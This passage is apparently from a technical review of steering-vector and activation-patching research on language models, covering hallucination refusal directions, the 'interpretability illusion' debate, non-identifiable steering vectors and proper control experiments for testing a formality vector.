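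Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (June 2026) reported an extreme case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and it made up an answer about 70% of the time. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated these questions from questions about real things with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of question separated them equally well, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

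This result probably has more to do with the choice of texts than with the mean difference itself. The vector represents the difference between questions about fake and real things, and Gemma usually responds to fake things by inventing an answer, so we might expect making a question seem more fake to produce more invented answers. To get refusals, it would make more sense to compare refusals with made-up answers to the same kind of question. The experiment does show that a model can contain a clear signal that something doesn't exist and still not refuse to answer.

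Galeone and colleagues' main result is the angle between a detection direction and a control direction. They built the control direction by hand from the output vectors of individual tokens, subtracting the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It" from the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I". They also built a second detection direction by hand, from "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It" and "This" minus "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo" and "1". The cosine similarity between the two hand-picked directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models and was almost identical before and after Gemma's instruction tuning. The researchers interpret this as a consistent sign that models keep detection and action largely separate.

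The overlap between the word lists could explain much of this consistency. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If all token output vectors were equally long and perpendicular, these three shared words alone would produce a cosine similarity of 0.11. Real output vectors don't meet these conditions exactly, but the same lists would tend to give a small positive value in any model. The cosine similarity between the control direction and the mean difference, which doesn't depend on a second word list, was −0.06.

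Adding the hand-picked detection direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so "failed control" is also too strong a description of it. The researchers then rotated it 15 degrees towards the control direction and tested it on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously fake names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 questions about real things. But they didn't test the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 fake names, the unrotated direction had produced 17 refusals (85%) and the rotated one 18 (90%), so the rotation may have contributed very little.

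Galeone and colleagues also found that the angle between the detection and steering directions doesn't predict which behaviours are easy to steer. For comparison, they made Gemma write JSON without the code-block markers it normally adds. A single direction built from output vectors both detected the markers and removed them every time. But a detection direction computed from activations was nearly perpendicular to it, as with made-up answers, so a large angle doesn't mean that steering will fail.

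One suggested alternative is to check whether the direction that controls a behaviour can also detect it. The JSON direction had an AUROC of about 1 for detection, and the refusal direction about 0.7. With only two behaviours to compare, this is still a hypothesis.

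## What a successful steering experiment proves

Suppose that researchers add a vector v to a model's activations and the text becomes more formal. They may conclude that the model represents formality along v, but this takes four further assumptions:

1. The text became more formal, and didn't just gain words that the judge associates with formality.
2. The vector worked through the parts of the model that normally make its text formal.
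3. No very different vector would have worked as well.
4. An arbitrary push of the same size would not have worked.

The measurement failed for Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector, which raised the ratings for forgiveness while the model's choices became less forgiving. The other three assumptions can fail even when the measurement is perfect.

### Pathways that the model doesn't normally use

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an edit can work through the wrong pathway. Its example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The three hidden neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so the signal runs through the third. The paper calls the first neuron disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant,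 because it would have a strong effect but is always zero.

Their test is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Researchers run the model on one input and replace part of an activation with its value from a run on another input. For a direction v of length 1, the edit is

h ← h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h′ is the activation from the other run. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the copied values come from a run with the input 5.

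| Direction copied | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction changes the output exactly as the third neuron does, although neither half of the mixed direction has any effect alone. The first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the edit transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which is never active in normal operation.

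Steering can go wrong even more easily, because adding 2 to the second neuron also changes the output from 1 to 5. A mean difference would avoid this mistake, since the second neuron is zero for every input and so contributes nothing to the difference. The risk is greater for vectors trained by gradient descent, like those of Subramani and colleagues or ReFT-r1, because training can produce any direction that changes the output.

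Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence about Mary and John going to a shop that ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 contributes almost nothing.

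They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction inside that MLP. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations between prompts changes the output as intended. Here, copying the value along the direction from a prompt with the names in the opposite order should make the model answer "John". They measured the percentage by which the logit difference between the two names fell. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. They repeated the experiment in the residual stream after layer 8.

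| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the whole MLP activation, which transfers everything this MLP normally contributes, made the model slightly more confident of the right answer. The trained direction therefore had an effect that the MLP doesn't have in normal operation. The MLP might carry the signal twice, in two parts that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

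The residual stream, where most researchers add style vectors, is less exposed to this problem. The MLP's 3,072 hidden values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that was disconnected from all the later components. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token also passes through the stream, so none of it can bypass the edit.

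### Disagreement about the test

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had worked on DAS themselves, reject the word "illusion". They consider such results ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

They first apply the test to the three-neuron network. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the one everyone considers genuine. But part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. The genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect, so it fails the test.

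However, this calculation leaves the remaining vector at a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original experiments rescale it to length 1 and say that this would make the failure worse. Rescaling actually brings the output back to 5, so the genuine direction passes. But the mixed direction passes too, because rescaling what remains of it gives the same vector, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial here, since one could rotate the hidden layer so that the mixed direction takes the third neuron's role. In a real model, such a rotation would have to combine activations from different components.

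The second objection is that the MLP direction had too little effect on GPT-2's answers. It changed only 4.2% of them, which Wu and colleagues count as finding nothing, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. The logit difference can also fall a long way without changing any answers. For example, it falls by about half if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that models often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer.

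When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got nearly the same results, with about 70% of answers changed in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The two sides therefore disagree more about terminology than about the facts, and Geiger is also listed as an author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). The −8% is the most informative result for deciding whether a model uses a direction, regardless of how we describe the 46.7%.

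### When one direction does more than the whole activation

In both the MLP and the residual stream, the trained direction had a greater effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the activations from the two inputs, and w the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small changes,

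effect of copying along v = (v · w)(v · Δ)

effect of copying everything = w · Δ

If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each direction separately add up to the effect of copying them all together. One direction can have a larger effect than the total only if the others combined move the output the opposite way.

In their example, Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so copying everything has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and copying only along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output doesn't depend on anything that differs between the inputs, so copying everything has no effect. But copying along the halfway direction still has an effect of 0.5. This is the problem in the three-neuron network, reduced to two dimensions.

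A training objective that rewards a larger effect will favour such halfway directions. If w and Δ are the same for all pairs of inputs, and the angle between w and Δ is θ, the strongest direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of copying everything. This is 1.5 times at 60 degrees and 3.4 times at 80 degrees. The mean difference then has exactly the same effect as copying everything.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models. In one small Qwen model, they copied a single trained direction between positive and negative film reviews, at the last state before the output. This changed the log-odds of the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole input. At some places inside the models, ordinary distributed alignment search (DAS) had an effect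 where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

These experiments used interchange and one-word answers, so they don't measure how much training inflates a steering vector's score, but the same reasoning should apply. Training a vector to steer as strongly as possible may produce a better tool, but the higher steering score is not stronger evidence that the model represents the concept along that vector.

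### Whether a different vector would work as well

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors would have the same effect as v. Their proof uses the Jacobian J, which turns a small push into changes in the logits. Its null space contains every vector n for which Jn = 0. For any such n,

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

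so v and v + n change the logits identically. In the earlier example with three words, only the first entry of the activation affected the logits. The vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) would therefore have the same effect, although they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92.

The algebra is correct, but it covers only small changes to one activation, and J is different in every context. For v and v + n to be interchangeable as steering vectors, n would have to lie in the null space of J at every token of every text. Shafran and Geva found that the output in a typical context is sensitive to the equivalent of 47 directions or fewer. If these directions were completely different in each context, 100 tokens would cover all 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, leaving no n. The directions presumably overlap, so many vectors may be nearly interchangeable, but the proof doesn't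 show how many.

Even where the proof applies, it limits only what we can learn from outputs. We can still use recorded activations to distinguish v from v + n by checking whether formal and casual texts differ along n. If they don't, the mean difference won't contain n.

To show that the problem also exists in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed mean differences for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. They then added a random vector perpendicular to v and checked whether a classifier's scores for the trait changed. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect.

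But the random vectors had a length of 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had a length of 5, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 would turn it by only 11 degrees. We would then expect nearly the same text whether or not the null space is large.

A second test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the distance between the logits before and after. The results for formality were:

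| Model | Change from adding v | Further change from adding the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119.1 | 64.4 |

Across all traits and both models, the second change was 54% to 105% as large as the first, so these vectors were not in the null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath still take the result as support, because adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits 27% to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that perpendicular vector. We would therefore expect adding to have an effect about 29% smaller even if every direction affected the output equally, and in Qwen the effect was 27% to 33% smaller.

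The most surprising result is for sentiment in Llama, where the mean difference and the first principal component had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering with one or the other gave scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart. This would be remarkable if both vectors had made the text much more positive, but the scores could also be close because neither vector had much effect. The paper gives no effect size for either vector against the scores without steering, which it shows only as the starting points of curves for v.

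If the two vectors were equally long and their effects added up, the part of the principal component along v would lower sentiment 54% as much as v raises it. The rest would then have to raise sentiment 1.54 times as much as v does. A simpler explanation, consistent with the published numbers, is that neither vector had much effect at the strength used.

Another result counts against the claim. On prompts like those used to compute v, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations. The paper attributes this to greater variation in the classifier scores. But the measure already divides by the standard deviation, so more variation alone would make the measured change smaller.

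Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the size of the null space from how activations varied over 200 prompts, treating directions with almost no variation as having no effect. They acknowledge that they didn't verify this assumption. The dormant neuron in the three-neuron network is a counterexample, because it never varies but has the largest weight in the output. Also, if they recorded one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have counted as null whichever 200 prompts they used.

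It is probably still true that a steering vector isn't unique. Braun and colleagues give better evidence for this, since their vectors from different types of prompt were sometimes nearly perpendicular but steered about equally well. A successful experiment is therefore evidence that v is a direction that controls formality, but not that it is the only one.

### Random, perpendicular and matched controls

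Adding a large vector in almost any direction can make a model write worse, and a classifier may rate broken text as less formal or less truthful. To check for this, researchers repeat the experiment with a random vector, sometimes after removing its component along the steering vector v. The control vector needs to have the same length as v, since a much shorter one would probably have little effect whatever its direction.

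*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used both controls at matched length. The researchers trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and added its direction to every token's activation at one layer of Qwen2-7B. On 617 questions from TruthfulQA, the model's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at a strength of −5 and 52% at a strength of 5. The total change was 9.1 percentage points, or about 56 questions. Random directions changed the error rate by −0.8 points, and perpendicular ones by −0.3.

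These two controls are almost the same experiment, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is already nearly perpendicular to v. The half-point gap between them is about three questions and is mostly chance. Across six models, the learned direction changed the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points, and the difference from the perpendicular control was 4.1 to 9.6 points. In the model with the smallest effect, the control must therefore have moved the error rate at least 1.3 points in the opposite direction, so chance effects can be larger than those in Qwen2-7B.

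Outperforming a random vector is good evidence that the direction of the push matters, but weaker evidence that the effect is specific to correctness, because a random vector is easy to beat. Shafran and Geva found that mean differences can change a model's predictions much more than random directions can, whatever the concept. A harder control would be a vector for a different trait, adjusted to disturb unrelated text by the same amount. For correctness, a vector for cautious wording would be a good choice, since a model that hedges more may make fewer false claims without being better at telling what is true. For formality, vectors for politeness and for long sentences could serve as controls.

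Another useful control is to shuffle the labels "formal" and "casual" among the texts, recompute the mean difference, and scale it to the length of the steering vector v. Unlike a random vector, the resulting vector stays within the directions along which real activations vary.

### Four ways to test a formality vector

Adding v to the activations tests whether v is sufficient to make text more formal, while ablating the component along v tests whether that component is necessary for the formality the model normally produces. To claim that the model uses v, researchers also need to show that the differences along v that occur when it processes ordinary text affect how formal its output is.

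| Experiment | What success shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Pushing along v is sufficient to make text more formal | The push may work through an unusual pathway |
| Ablation | Formal text normally depends on the part along v | The removal may cause general damage |
| Interchange | A difference along v that occurs naturally is enough to change the text | The edited activation as a whole may still be unnatural |
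| Causal abstraction | v behaves like a variable in a stated explanation of the model | Other explanations may fit equally well |

Suppose we ask a model to write two messages about late rent, one to a landlord and one to a friend who owns the flat. The message to the landlord is formal, and the one to the friend is casual. The activations' average projection on v is 14 in the formal run and 10 in the casual one.

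Adding v at twice the mean difference raises the casual run from 10 to 18, above the average for formal text. The message may become more formal even if nothing like this addition happens when the model runs normally. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested formality only by adding a vector.

Ablation sets the projection in the formal run to 0, which is also far from both averages. If the message becomes casual but stays fluent, the model probably relies on something along v. If it becomes incoherent, ablation may have damaged far more than formality. Setting the projection to 12, the midpoint of the two averages, would be a gentler test. With either test, researchers should compare the result with ablating other directions, as Elazar and colleagues did. A null result is also ambiguous, because other parts of the model may compensate.

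Researchers also have to measure the effect on the model's own text. Cho and colleagues removed their correctness direction in five models, and the AUROC of linear probes for correctness fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They accurately call the direction necessary for detection, but they didn't check whether removing it changed the models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the models themselves depend on it.

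Interchange copies the projection of 14 from the formal run into the casual one. That projection and the rest of the casual activation each occur naturally, but the combination may not. In the three-neuron network, copying along the mixed direction gave the second neuron a value of 2, although it is zero for every real input. Researchers should also copy the whole activation at the same place. If this makes the message much more formal and copying only along v does nearly as well, v probably carries most of the relevant signal there. If copying along v makes the message more formal but copying the whole activation doesn't, the copy along v is probably activating a dormant pathway.

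This is harder to do for style than for names, because the two messages soon differ in length and wording, so there are no matching tokens to copy between. The cleanest measure would be the odds of one word over another near the start, such as "Dear" over "Hey", but that covers only a small part of formality.

Causal abstraction uses many interchanges to test a complete explanation. Researchers first write down a simple causal model. Here it might have one variable for formality, which depends on the recipient and determines the greeting, the use of contractions and the sign-off. They then change that variable in the simple model, make the matching interchange along v in the language model, and check whether the outputs agree. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases where they do. If copying along v changes "Hey" to "Dear" but leaves the contractions and sign-off casual,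 v represents something narrower than formality.

A score of 100% means that the simple model predicts the effects of every intervention tested. Scores are lower in practice, and Wu and colleagues cite about 85% for an explanation of how Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. They also warn that an empty explanation can score well. In the earlier experiments on facts, researchers trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Such a test supports only the explanation that the model returns whatever answer came with the copied value. A test of formality should therefore use recipients, subjects and wordings that played no part in finding v.
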